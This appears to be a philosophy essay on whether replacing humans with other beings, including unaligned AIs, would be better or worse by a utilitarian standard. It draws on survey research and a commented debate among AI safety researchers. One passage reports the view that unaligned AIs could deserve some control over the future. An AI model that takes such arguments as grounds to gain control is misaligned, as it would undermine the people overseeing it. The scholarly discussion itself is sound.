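Ten humans each have a welfare of 60 and farm a hundred animals, whose lives go slightly badly, at −5 each. The humans' total is 600 and the animals' is −500, so the overall total is 100. Without the farming, the animals would never be born, and the humans would miss the meat and drop to 55 each, so the overall total would be 550. Ending the farming would lower the humans' total by 50 but avoid 500 units of misery.

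The farming is better by 600 to 550 if only the humans count, but ending it is much better if everyone counts. The animals' lives and the method of adding are the same in both cases, so the verdict changes only because of who is counted. With everyone counted, the choice between the total and the average doesn't matter here, because ending the farming also raises the average, from about 0.9 to 55. Ending the farming is also better on a critical-level view at any level from zero up.

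The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* lists impartiality and inclusivity as separate features of classical utilitarianism. The distinction is useful in the example because a judge who counts all ten humans equally and ignores the animals is still impartial among the beings she counts. Applying Bentham's "everybody" also requires deciding who is included.

Some people give animals' welfare less weight than humans' by multiplying it by a fraction *k*. For them, the farming is better only if 600 − 500*k* is more than 550, so *k* must be below one tenth. Someone who counts an animal's suffering at a fifth of an equal amount of human suffering is a speciesist by definition, but she should still want the farming to end.

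Farming could also give the higher total without any discount, if the animals felt as little as snails may. With their lives valued at −0.4 instead of −5, the total with farming would be 560. Better evidence about animal minds could change the verdict of someone who defends the farm for this reason, but not necessarily the verdict of someone who discounts the animals' suffering.

A strict person-affecting view also supports the farming, but for a different reason. The animals would never have existed without it, so on that view their absence doesn't benefit them, and only the humans' loss of 50 counts. The verdict would be the same if the hundred miserable beings were human, which most people would take as a reason to reject the strict version.

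Sometimes nobody knows whether a being has any welfare. Utilitarians usually handle uncertainty by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. By this method, in an example from *Types of Utilitarianism*, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than a 50% chance of saving 150, because it saves 100 lives on average instead of 75. Suppose the twenty newcomers are either conscious and living at 50 or feel nothing and have no welfare, and let *p* be the probability that they are conscious. The expected total with them is 400 + 1,000*p*, which exceeds 600 if *p* is above 20%. So a utilitarian could favour the change while thinking that the newcomers probably feel nothing.

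### What makes a life go well

All these numbers assume a way to measure *w*, and the three main theories of welfare measure different things.

According to *hedonism*, a being's welfare is the balance of its good experiences over its bad ones. Classical utilitarians, including Bentham and Sidgwick, were hedonists. Suppose one of the old farmers moves to the coast, and her daughter tells her every year that the festivals are thriving, when they have actually stopped. The farmer dies content. On the hedonist view, the end of the festivals did not reduce her welfare, even though she wanted them to continue, because it never affected how she felt.

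Some people find it mean-spirited to make pleasant feelings the whole purpose of ethics. Sidgwick thought this reaction was aimed at people who pursue only their own happiness, which is narrow and short-lived. The happiness of "the innumerable multitude of sentient beings, present and to come" seemed to him a goal big enough to satisfy the imagination. His reply may answer the complaint about selfishness, but it doesn't address the deceived farmer's objection, which would be that she wanted real festivals.

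On a *preference view*, welfare depends on getting what one wants, so the farmer's life went worse than she knew, because the festivals had stopped. If her wishes about the valley still count after her death, events a century later could also make her life go worse. Many supporters of preference views limit which wishes count to avoid this result.

Values enter the utilitarian's sum in this way, but it can take a great deal of frustration to change the result. Suppose the ten humans hate sharing their home, and this lowers their welfare from 40 to 10 each. The total with the newcomers is still 1,100, well above the 600 without them. The humans' objection would change the result only if their welfare fell below −40 each. The newcomers' own wishes are already included in the 50.

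On an *objective list* theory, certain things are good for a being whether or not it enjoys or wants them. Friendship, knowledge and achievement are common candidates. The deceived farmer's life may then have gone worse because she was wrong about something important to her, or because she lost a real connection with her community.

Such a list can favour humans without mentioning them. If it includes raising children, beings who have no children will score lower however content they are. The formula still treats equal welfare equally, but the measure is designed around a human life. That could be defensible, since some human goods may be good for any being capable of them. But the author of a list ought to explain why a good that matters to her would also be good for a creature built very differently, a step that is easy to skip. In the newcomers example, a less favourable list might cut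 their score from 50 to 20, and the total would still rise to 800. The total would fall only if they scored below 10.

A utilitarian's judgment of a large change depends on her theory of welfare as well as her theory of population. Two utilitarians who agree on every fact about a group of newcomers may still disagree about whether the newcomers' lives are good at all.

### Two meanings of "cosmopolitan"

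Barnett contrasted present human values with an ethic he called both utilitarian and "cosmopolitan." People use "cosmopolitan" for two attitudes that often go together but don't have to.

The impartial utilitarian standard counts every being's welfare equally, wherever that being lives and whatever it is. It doesn't require warmth towards strangers. A man could find them ugly and their music unbearable, and still give their suffering as much weight as his own.

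The other attitude is to welcome strange beings and unfamiliar ways of life. Someone with this attitude would be glad to learn of a distant planet of creatures whose friendships and jokes she could never understand. She needn't want to maximize any sum. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, uses "cosmopolitan" in roughly this sense in his post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, where he argues that a machine would not acquire such values automatically.

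A comment under that post shows how personal this welcome can be. The commenter might pay five dollars to have all the fish's preferences satisfied, but if the same money could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. He cares about the fish, but partly by hoping that they will come to share something he treasures. A preference utilitarian would compare the two plans only by how well each satisfied the preferences of everyone affected.

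The two attitudes can lead people to prefer different futures. Suppose one future has a hundred very different peoples and a total welfare of 5,000, while another has a single kind of contented being, repeated many times, and a total of 5,100. Someone who weighs all welfare equally and adds it up has to prefer the second. Someone who loves variety will probably prefer the first, which doesn't show any prejudice against the contented beings.

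Barnett himself sometimes uses the word to talk about what beings are owed once they exist, rather than about adding up. He wrote that he saw little reason to think unaligned AIs less deserving of life and liberty "from a cosmopolitan moral perspective", and that he would be happy to give them some control over the future, as he would with human children who didn't share his exact values. This argument doesn't imply that a future with more such beings would be better.

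## How far people's values depart from the utilitarian standard

Most people care less about strangers than about their own families, and less about animals than about people. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure these differences.

People may act differently from how a utilitarian would recommend for several reasons. Suppose a man spends his bonus on piano lessons for his daughter, when the same money would have protected many strangers' children from malaria. He may think his daughter ought to come first, which is a value the utilitarian standard leaves out. He may think he ought to have sent the money abroad and feel ashamed that he didn't, in which case his will is weak but his values may be close to a utilitarian's. Or he may think that children do best when parents look after their own. A utilitarian could also accept that parents should do this, if it produced more welfare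 than the alternatives.

### Strangers

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) designed a questionnaire to measure how utilitarian ordinary people are. Eleven moral philosophers, including Peter Singer and John Broome, reviewed an initial set of 94 statements. The researchers then tested 77 statements on 960 people recruited online and kept nine. Five are about *impartial beneficence*, which means helping everyone equally, even at great personal sacrifice. Two examples are that people should care equally about everyone on the planet, and that you must sacrifice your own leg if nothing else will save a stranger's life. The other four are about *instrumental harm*, which means hurting innocent people for the greater good. One example is that it is acceptable to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

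People rated each of the nine statements from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The average rating was 3.58 in the first sample and 3.50 in a second sample of 282. Only 5% of the first sample and 4% of the second averaged 5 or more across all nine statements. On the five statements about beneficence, 16% of each sample averaged 5 or more.

Answers to the statements about harm are weaker evidence about the utilitarian standard than they seem, because someone who would never torture anyone can still agree that it is better if hundreds of people survive. A utilitarian could also support a strict rule against torture, because people who are sure that torture will save lives are often wrong. Low scores on these four statements mostly show that people reject consequentialism.

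The two attitudes are also only weakly related in the general public. Among the 282 people, the correlation between beneficence and harm scores was 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People with more empathy scored higher on beneficence and lower on harm. Among 81 graduate students and academics in moral philosophy, however, the correlation between the two scores was 0.75. Philosophers seem to accept or reject utilitarianism as a whole, whereas most other people who like the idea of equal concern don't feel committed to the rest of the theory.

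Kahane and colleagues also collected evidence on whether people are partial because they lack the willpower to be impartial. They described people who put themselves or their country ahead of a greater good, for instance by declining to make a sacrifice for distant strangers, and asked the 282 participants how wrong this was. The average answer was 2.34 on a scale from 1 ("not at all wrong") to 7 ("very wrong"). People who believed in impartiality but failed to live up to it would presumably have judged this more harshly.

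Yet the same participants were almost exactly neutral about an explicit statement of utilitarianism, averaging 2.99 on a five-point scale. Under that statement, animals' welfare counts, and the needs of family and friends never count for more than anyone else's. Kahane and colleagues think utilitarian principles can sound attractive until people see what follows from them, and they cite earlier work in which people who endorsed such principles still held opposing ones. Asking people only about the principle will therefore make the gap look smaller than it is.

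One weakness of the questionnaire is that someone who refuses to give up a leg may care about strangers as much as about his friends, but think that morality can't demand so much of anybody. The participants may also be unrepresentative, since about 80% of them had been to college.

A much larger survey avoids the problem about sacrifice by asking people to divide money they could not keep. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports interviews with 63,788 people in 60 countries, nearly all by telephone, in late 2020 and early 2021. People imagined that they had $1,000, or a comparable amount in local money, and had to split all of it between two others with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from their own country. The other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. They also divided the money between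 a stranger from their own country and one from anywhere in the world.

A utilitarian would split money equally between two equally well-off people, because extra money usually helps a person less the more of it he gets. On average, though, people gave 63.4% to the person closer to them. They favored relatives most and people who shared only their religion or ethnic background least. They still clearly favored compatriots over foreigners.

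Cappelen and colleagues offer a simple way to turn these splits into weights. If the benefit of money grows with the logarithm of the amount, a giver will divide it in proportion to how much each person matters to her. A split of 63.4 to 36.6 then means that the closer person matters about 1.7 times as much as the stranger. This is only a rough average, because individuals differ so much. About 27% of respondents split the money equally every time, 6% always gave everything to the closer person, and 60% favoured the closer person but did not always give them everything. The remaining 7% gave slightly more to the stranger.

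The survey directly tested whether people favour those close to them out of weak will, while believing that they shouldn't. Interviewers asked half the respondents what they would do with the money, and the other half what they would do if they did what was *morally right*. If weak will were the main cause, the second group should have given strangers much more, but its average gift to the closer person was only 0.6 percentage points lower. Telling people to assume that both recipients were equally good people made no clear difference either. Most of the favouritism therefore looks like a value that differs from the utilitarian one, or at least a different belief about what people owe their relatives and friends.

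Favouritism might still come from a rule that a utilitarian could endorse. It is stronger in countries with a history of tight kinship networks, and in those that long relied on irrigation, which requires neighbours to cooperate. Standing by relatives and neighbours there may have made everyone's life better. But even if the habit spread because it was useful, people may not value it for that reason, and a woman who gives her brother most of a sum of money is probably thinking about him rather than the general benefit.

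People in China, India and Israel gave only about 26% to the more distant person, while people in Ethiopia gave about 46%. But country of residence explains only 8.4% of the variation between individuals, so people in the same country can differ almost as much as people in different countries. People in rich countries are, if anything, slightly less impartial than people in poorer ones, although some psychologists had expected the opposite.

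The money was imaginary, and the question measures only how people rank others against each other. Someone who would never give money away could split the $1,000 equally and count as fully impartial. The researchers also concluded that many people who seemed to favour strangers had their answers recorded backwards, so they reversed the answers of 6.8% of the respondents. Most of the results are very similar without this correction.

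### Animals and artificial minds

*The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018) studied concern for other species using a new scale that measures how strongly people base a being's moral worth on its species. People's scores were stable over four weeks and helped to predict whether they would give money or time to help animals and which foods they would choose. People valued some species less than others even after the researchers controlled for people's beliefs about the animals' intelligence and sentience. High scorers were also more likely to hold racist, sexist and homophobic attitudes. Oxford's Uehiro Centre wrote on its blog that what to conclude from such findings is a separate, moral question.

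Beliefs about animal minds are hard to measure, so a sceptic could say the researchers had not fully accounted for them. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (*Humans first*, 2022) dealt with this by telling participants what the animals' minds were like. In their first study, 250 Americans read about research on the surprising abilities of some chimpanzees and the possibility of training chimpanzees to do much more. They then considered cases in which a human and a chimpanzee both urgently needed help. The mental abilities of each varied across the cases, and some of the humans had severe impairments. A later study replaced the chimpanzees with members of imaginary extraterrestrial species, some of which were typically very intelligent.

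Across six studies with 2,217 participants, most people put humans ahead of other beings, even those with equal or superior mental abilities. People also gave more weight to individuals with greater mental ability, but ability mattered more for animals than for humans.

Participants disagreed about why humans should come first. Many thought that every being should favour its own species, so an extraterrestrial should rescue another extraterrestrial before a human. This value is holder-relative, like a parent's loyalty to her own children. Others tended to think that humans matter more in absolute terms, so even the extraterrestrial should save the human. The difference would matter if newcomers were replacing humans, because someone who thinks every species should favour its own would side with the humans but couldn't object to the newcomers favouring their own.

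A choice between one human and one chimpanzee doesn't show how strong the preference is, because a person who valued the chimpanzee at 99% of the human would still choose the human every time. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) varied the numbers in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*. In two studies with 622 participants in total, they asked adults and children aged five to nine whether to save some number of people or some number of dogs or pigs. Nearly all the adults chose to save one human over a hundred dogs or pigs. The children often preferred to save several dogs over one human, and most preferred to save ten pigs over one human.

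An adult who would let a hundred pigs die to save one human could still be a utilitarian if he thinks a pig's life contains very little welfare. He might also be counting the grief of the human's family. The chimpanzee studies make it unlikely that beliefs about animal minds fully explain these choices. The children's answers suggest that people learn to rank humans so far above animals as they grow up, though the ranking they learn could still be correct.

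Weakness of will can't explain people's answers in these experiments, because nobody had to give anything up. It better explains what people eat. Most people don't want to hurt animals but eat them anyway, which psychologists call the *meat paradox*. Caviola and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people judged pigs, cows and chickens less capable of suffering than dogs, cats and horses. People were also more inclined to play down animals' minds if they had just eaten meat or expected to eat some soon. They seem to adopt these beliefs because they are convenient. Many would have to change their diet or think less of themselves if they believed that pigs suffer as much as dogs.

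People also care about things that have no welfare. In *Moral Expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) asked people how close to the centre of their moral concern they would place various entities, including relatives, foreigners, animals, plants and natural environments. Those with wider moral concern were more willing to make sacrifices for others. But wider concern isn't always more utilitarian. Someone who would save an ancient forest before a village of strangers cares about more than her own kind, yet is no closer to the utilitarian standard.

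*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of American adults from 2021 and 2023, with 3,500 responses in all. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that has feelings, but 69% supported a ban on building it. Some people must have supported both, which is consistent, because a person can want sentient AI to have rights if it exists and still prefer that nobody build it. Support for a ban does not prove that people discount the welfare of machines, since they may fear that sentient machines would suffer or would harm humans, and a utilitarian could share either fear. Opinion may also have changed since 2023, because AI has changed a great deal.

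### People who do not yet exist

*Population Ethical Intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones, as a utilitarian would. This conflicts with person-affecting views, which don't count a new happy life as a gain, though many philosophers have thought common sense supports those views.

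Participants were less consistent about how to add lives together. They preferred populations with higher total welfare and populations with higher average welfare, although one can rise while the other falls. Their concern for the average even led them to approve of adding suffering people to a miserable world. Suppose ten people live at −50 each. Adding ten more at −20 raises the average from −50 to −35 but increases total misery from 500 units to 700. Encouraging participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total.

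If a little reflection weakens the preference for a higher average, that preference isn't a settled value. The shift is some evidence that people's idealised values about population are closer to the utilitarian standard than their first answers are. But the participants reflected only briefly, and on abstract populations. A participant can say it is good to create happy people without being willing to give up her home to make room for them. The farmers in the valley could have agreed that twenty thousand happy newcomers would be a good thing as long as they lived elsewhere.

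### The end of humanity

Many utilitarians think human extinction would be far worse than any catastrophe that humanity could recover from. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) ran studies with 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States to test whether other people agree. They adapted a thought experiment of Derek Parfit's to compare three possible futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone can rank these, so the question is whether the bigger loss is between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and everyone dead.

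In a world of eight billion, killing 80% of people would cause 6.4 billion deaths, and killing everyone would add another 1.6 billion. If we count only the deaths, the first loss is greater. But killing everyone would also prevent all the later generations that the survivors would have had. If those people would have had good lives, the final 1.6 billion deaths are by far the greater loss on the total view.

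Only about a quarter of the British public sample thought extinction was uniquely bad when given the plain version of the story. The share was higher when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and higher still when the researchers pointed out that survivors would recover and that humanity would last for a very long time. It rose to about three quarters when the future after recovery would be much better than life today in every way.

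These changes suggest that people gave the first answer because hearing about billions of deaths made them think mainly about the dying, not because they were indifferent to future people. They may also doubt that the future will be good, and a utilitarian who shared that doubt would be less troubled by losing it. The disagreement therefore seems to be largely about what people have in mind and what kind of future they expect.

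The researchers also ask about a world that is empty of people afterwards. They don't ask how people would judge extinction if other beings with good lives replaced humanity, which matters a great deal for replacement. People may think extinction uniquely bad because it wastes a wonderful future or because that future ought to be ours, and they would give the same answer in this survey either way. Happy successors would console people who hold the first view but might make extinction seem worse to those who hold the second. The rescue choices in *Humans first* suggest that many people would at least prefer the humans, but saving one person before one extraterrestrial is very different from choosing between two civilisations.

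### Money, wilderness and births

Barnett relied more on what people do than on what they tell researchers. He noted that gifts and charity made up only 3.1% of American household spending in 2019. Most of the rest went on the household itself, for things like housing and cars. Kahane and colleagues give similar figures for Britain, where the median donation was £168 a year and the median salary about £27,000. Someone on that salary who followed the effective altruists' common pledge to give at least 10% of their income would give at least £2,700, about sixteen times the median donation. None of the four most popular causes among British donors focused on poor countries, where the money could arguably do most good.

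A utilitarian can defend a good deal of spending on one's own family, because people usually know what their families need and keep working partly to provide it. But if the benefit of money grows with the logarithm of income, as in the $1,000 question, an extra pound does a hundred times as much good for someone with a hundredth of your income. It is hard to think of a rule that would maximise welfare and still have people give as little as they do now to those much poorer than themselves.

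Some of the shortfall is surely weakness of will, since many people mean to give more and forget. But the mild judgments in Kahane's dilemmas suggest most people see nothing very wrong with putting themselves first.

One reader of Barnett's post thought the gap might close by itself once people are rich enough, because they may then have all they want for themselves and use the rest of their money according to their moral values. Barnett replied that people today are far richer than their ancestors and not obviously more generous. The survey by Cappelen and colleagues doesn't support the reader's idea either, because people with higher incomes were slightly less impartial than others in the same country. But the survey was taken at one moment, so it doesn't show how people change as they grow richer, and nobody in it was anywhere near as rich as the reader was imagining.

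Barnett's next example is wilderness. Utilitarians often favour intervening in nature to reduce the suffering of wild animals, while most people want to keep wild places wild. Selfishness explains little of this preference, because most supporters of a distant nature reserve get nothing from it. Some value wildness for its own sake, or value the species more than the individual animals, and they really do depart from the utilitarian standard. Others have never thought about how wild animals usually die. Still others think that people who interfere with an ecosystem tend to damage it, and a cautious utilitarian would agree, at least for now. To separate these groups, we would have to ask people about an intervention that was certain to improve the animals' lives and had no side effects. Anyone who still opposed it would be valuing wildness above the animals' welfare.

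Barnett also notes that although birth rates are falling, he knows of no country that has suggested forcing people to have children, or letting parents sell their children's labour to make large families profitable. He takes this as a sign that people don't share the aims of total utilitarianism.

This is the weakest of his examples, because most utilitarians would reject those policies too. Forced pregnancy would cause terrible suffering, unwanted children often have worse lives, and a government with the power to impose it would be dangerous in other ways. People who refuse to coerce births may also think, like Caviola and Althaus's participants, that more happy people would be a good thing. Their attitudes to harmless ways of increasing the population would be better evidence. If a country could add a million happy people without making anyone worse off, and its citizens didn't care whether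 it did, they would show the indifference Barnett has in mind.

Apart from wanting children of their own, people create new beings mostly to get something else. They breed chickens for food, for example, not so that more chickens can enjoy life. Even if people say in surveys that a happy life is valuable, they rarely spend money to create one for its own sake.

### How wide the gaps are

These departures can't all be measured on one scale, but some can be compared. When people divide imaginary money, they give a stranger a little under three fifths as much weight as someone closer. When adults decide whom to rescue, they give a pig less than a hundredth as much weight as a human. Even if part of that difference reflects honest beliefs about pigs, the gap between species is much wider than the gap between one human and another. The gap between oneself and everyone else is also very wide, judging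 by what people keep for themselves. Once they have the relevant facts, most people come fairly close to the utilitarian standard on the value of creating happy people and on the loss of a very good human future.

The two standards are therefore most likely to agree about a large change if it affects only humans and requires little sacrifice from living people. Replacing humans with another kind of being would raise the questions on which people's values are furthest from the utilitarian's.

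Most people still share a lot with utilitarians. Almost everyone thinks that suffering is bad, that happiness is good and that, other things being equal, it is better to save more lives than fewer. Kahane and colleagues treat these ideas as commonplace, and say that a person must accept much more to be a utilitarian. Ordinary people may even give suffering more weight than utilitarians do. In *Population Ethical Intuitions*, participants thought that a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones for its existence to be good overall. On the total view, equal numbers would cancel out if the happy people were as happy as the unhappy ones were miserable. So even people who don't mind future beings being strange could object if a utilitarian recommended a future with vast numbers of happy beings and a smaller but still enormous number of miserable ones.

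## Whether losing present values makes the future worse

Suppose two of the valley's two thousand farmers are convinced utilitarians. They would accept the end of the festivals if it raised total welfare. But they may still hesitate to let other people take over the valley, because they know it has at least two utilitarians now and there may be none among the newcomers.

Their worry doesn't depend on loyalty to the valley, so it could give even an impartial utilitarian a reason to resist large changes to humanity. It rests on four premises:

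1. The change replaces the values people hold today with other values.
2. Some people today hold good values, which for a utilitarian means that they want the world to contain more welfare.
3. The new values are less likely to include the good ones, or will give them less influence.
4. The less influence good values have, the less welfare there will be.

If all four premises are true, the change makes the future worse in expectation, even by the utilitarian standard. People who argue this way often leave out the premise that connects influence with welfare. That premise isn't obvious, because the newcomers in the valley could all be indifferent to total welfare and still raise it by living well.

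### A lottery with a million tickets

In a comment on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Rohin Shah called it "pretty wild" to think that AIs with unknown values would serve total utilitarianism better than humans would, given that we know some humans are total utilitarians.

Shah's model has a million value systems that someone could hold while using humanity's general moral concepts. One is the target, which he called "Rohin's values", though he said readers could substitute utilitarianism. Humans hold a random selection of the million, and we know the selection includes the target. If humans hold a thousand value systems with equal influence, the target has a weight of 1/1,000.

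Now suppose newcomers draw their values afresh from the same million value systems. If they hold *S* of them, the target has an *S*/1,000,000 chance of being included, and a weight of 1/*S* if it is. Its expected weight is therefore 1/1,000,000, whatever *S* is. Keeping human values gives the target a thousand times that weight.

That factor of a thousand comes entirely from what we know about the draw that has already happened. A new draw would be better for a value system that no human holds, because it would have one chance in a million of being selected, and at present it has none. The model therefore implies only that someone whose values are already in the selection should not ask for another draw, not that human values are better than other values. A slaveholder could use this argument as easily as a utilitarian. Shah explained that he only wanted to show why redrawing looks bad to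 someone who has values, all else being equal. He added that in a real case, the worry depends on how closely the new values correlate with the old ones.

The model also assumes that newcomers are no more likely to hold the target value system than any of the other 999,999. If utilitarians instead had 1/200 of the influence among newcomers, redrawing would be five times better for utilitarianism than keeping human values. The model does not show which assumption is closer to the truth.

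### Children replace their parents too

Barnett asked whether Shah felt the same way about the next generation of humans. We know some living people are utilitarians, but we don't know what the people who replace them will value. If swapping known values for unknown ones is bad, then ordinary births and deaths seem bad for the same reason.

*Value drift* is change over time in the values held by those who shape the world. Barnett expected Shah to argue either that human values are innate, which Barnett thought had little evidence, or that long experience shows that they drift slowly. But hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 or 1,000 years ago, so Barnett thought utilitarianism might be quite fragile even among humans.

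Shah agreed that a future generation could be a disaster by his standards, for instance if it believed that the only glory is in war and that people should enslave their enemies. But he expected his values to correlate more closely with future humans' values than with unaligned AIs' values, because he shares far more background with future humans. The shared background needn't be genetic, since some values may help almost any human culture thrive without helping a culture of AIs. Shah also thought that people might soon be able to set their culture's values much more deliberately.

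How much a correlation helps depends on how long it lasts. Suppose each generation inherits nine tenths of its parents' values and draws the rest from the million at random. After ten generations, the target's expected weight falls from 0.001 to about 0.00035, which is still 350 times better than a complete redraw. After sixty-five generations, or roughly 1,600 years, it is only about twice as good as a redraw. Someone who cares about the next few centuries could therefore reasonably fear a sudden change much more than slow drift. Over a million years, the difference between the two nearly vanishes unless somebody stops the drift, which Shah thought might happen.

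But the history Barnett mentioned can also support a more hopeful view of value drift. If there were hardly any utilitarians a thousand years ago, a medieval council that could fix everyone's values would have stopped utilitarianism from spreading. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great on its own terms*, an online discussion of moral progress, makes the same point about the Romans that Arbital makes about the ancient Greeks. If people change their values partly because they learn something, later values could be better than earlier ones. The present generation is not well placed to judge this, because any judgement made from before or after a change in values is suspect. But a utilitarian can at least say that, whatever the Romans would have thought of it, the abolition of slavery raised welfare.

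Barnett concluded from the threat of drift that anyone who wants to preserve this generation's values should try to keep this generation alive, since its values may die with it. Shah thought it would be much better to spread one's values to other people. He said it would be odd for effective altruists to build their movement by keeping the present generation from dying. Barnett replied that Shah was confusing furthering his own values with furthering those of his generation. Shah said he had only ever meant his own. A utilitarian is in the same position, because she disagrees with most of her generation and has no general reason to want its values to last.

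### Why some people are utilitarians

Barnett doubted that utilitarians are a lucky accident of human history. He pointed out that humans aren't very obsessed with building pyramids, and a pyramid is a simple shape that many civilisations would think of, so aliens might easily care about pyramids as much as we do or more. "Create lots of good conscious experiences" is also a fairly simple goal, at least for beings that have experiences. Since few humans pursue it, other minds wouldn't have to be very utilitarian to match us.

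Shah answered by asking why any humans are utilitarians. If the reason were only that the idea is simple, he would expect other minds to reach it too. But he thought it mattered a great deal that humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. Minds without these might understand utilitarianism perfectly and have no interest in it. He guessed that AIs would build fewer pyramids, but he thought the two cases differed in an important way, because some people want to maximise welfare and he knew of nobody who wants to maximise pyramids.

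The argument then turned to whether new minds would have the feelings that Shah thought important. Barnett expected sophisticated AIs to be conscious. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it may be a common result of intelligence. Leading theories also tend to explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way.

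Shah thought this showed at most that consciousness is common among minds that evolved. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pain may be how evolution solved that problem. Engineers can separate learning from acting. In the usual method of training an AI, an outside procedure scores the system's output and then adjusts the system, which never receives the score as something it could feel. Shah gave about a 20% chance that something like this makes pleasure and pain unnecessary, but called the number very made-up.

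The evidence on empathy is also limited. Barnett said that utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, more common among autistic people, who on average share others' emotions less. Kahane and colleagues' survey gives Shah some support, since people with more empathy were more in favor of helping strangers. But Shah didn't trust such comparisons. Nearly every human has some empathy, so we can learn little about a mind that has none by comparing humans.

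Barnett also argued that humans have many intuitions that oppose utilitarianism, such as wanting to leave nature alone, and that AIs might not share them. Shah reversed the argument, saying that humans also have utilitarian intuitions that AIs might not share. AIs that lacked both kinds of intuition still wouldn't be utilitarians. Barnett thought the two arguments were not symmetrical and that Shah had left out the best reasons for thinking so, but he didn't give those reasons.

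Shah's more general argument was that AIs will differ from humans, and a mind that differs from humans will on average have fewer human traits. Barnett thought this was weak, because a mind can differ from ours without being worse. Both are partly right. A very different mind probably won't share humans' unusual traits. But humans also have traits that lower total welfare, including indifference to distant strangers, and a different mind might lack those instead. Difference therefore counts against AIs only if concern for everyone's welfare is rare among minds in general, which was the original question.

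Part of the disagreement came from the word "unaligned". Barnett meant AIs that don't share the preferences of their makers or users, but that companies have trained on human writing and made suitable for working with people. In terms of the lottery, these AIs would draw most of their values from human ones. He compared them to employees, who want different things from their employers but usually cooperate. Shah replied that if people had shaped AIs that successfully, he might well agree with Barnett, but he would call it doing fairly well at alignment.

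### Welfare that somebody means to create

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher who commented on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argued that a small amount of influence by utilitarians could matter enormously.

A farmer who keeps hens to sell eggs creates some hen welfare, good or bad, as a by-product. Spending the same money on giving hens the best possible lives would do far more for them. Greenblatt expected the difference to be vast for artificial minds. Computers that run an economy may produce little welfare, but computers designed to run the best possible lives might produce an immense amount with the same resources. He therefore expected the great majority of future value to come from people trying to create it.

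A calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *w* be the share of resources that people devote to creating welfare, *D* the welfare they create with each unit of resources, and *d* the by-product welfare from each unit of everything else. The value of the future is then

value = *wD* + (1 − *w*)*d*

In this example, *d* is 1 and *w* is the target's weight in Shah's model. The numbers are only illustrative, since neither Shah nor Greenblatt gave a value for *D*.

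| *D* | Human values kept (*w* = 1/1,000) | Values redrawn (*w* = 1/1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.009 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 1.999 | 1.001 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,001 | about 2 |

Redrawing everyone's values lowers the value of the future by less than 1% if deliberate effort is ten times as productive, and by 99.8% if it is a million times as productive. Utilitarians lose the same amount of influence in both cases, nearly all of it.

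Newcomers might also produce a different amount of by-product welfare than humans do. If they produced 10% more, their future would be better whenever *D* was below about 101. If *D* were a million, they would need to produce a thousand times as much as humans for their future to be as good.

Barnett suggested that unaligned AIs might produce more welfare than humans because they might be far more numerous, though each would consume less. If alignment goes well, a fairly small human population may instead become extremely rich. A utilitarian could prefer the larger population. Greenblatt thought that in both cases this welfare would be negligible next to the welfare that people created on purpose, and he wasn't convinced that there would be more AIs.

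Barnett also objected to treating consumption as a minor source of welfare. People consume things largely to be happy, and if an AI gives itself an intensely happy life for selfish reasons, that happiness counts as much as if someone else had provided it out of kindness. Greenblatt replied that selfish beings have little reason to create other happy beings, so there would be far fewer of them. Ten billion humans enjoying themselves would use a huge supply of resources very inefficiently. This seems right for humans, who can each enjoy only so much, but it is less clearly right for a mind that could keep enlarging itself and its own happiness.

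People with good values might also control a larger share of resources than their share of the population. Greenblatt imagined that 10% of people want to use vast amounts of computation to do good, while the other 90% compete for status. The 90% might spend their money on land on Earth or the best-looking stars and sell their computing power cheaply to the altruists. But a small group of altruistic newcomers could make the same bargain with their neighbours, so this raises *w* on both sides of the comparison.

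By-product welfare can be negative, as it is on the worst farms. One reader of Barnett's post suggested that fear and stress might be useful to working AIs and therefore common among them. If *d* were −1 for humans and newcomers alike, and *D* were 10, both futures would have a value of about −1. If *D* were a million, the value would be about 999 with human values and almost exactly zero without them. If most activity causes suffering, people who deliberately try to do good matter more, provided they are effective.

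### Slightly wrong values

In Shah's model, values either match the target or are useless to it, but real values can also be near misses. Greenblatt thought that two groups might both try to create good experiences but disagree about which are best, so that one group's efforts could easily be worth a hundredth as much by the other's standards. Even so, suppose such near misses controlled a tenth of the resources among newcomers. With *D* at a million, they would produce a tenth of 10,000, or 1,000, which is the same as the exact target produces with its thousandth of human resources. The harm from a redraw may therefore depend more on how much the near misses are worth than on how often newcomers match the target exactly.

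Eliezer Yudkowsky claims in *Value is Fragile* that any future not shaped by "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals will contain hardly anything of worth. He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind that lacked boredom might replay a single perfect experience until the end of time. Another might seek the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend without ever doing either. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says that several different losses of this kind would each destroy all value, though he doesn't say that every such loss would.

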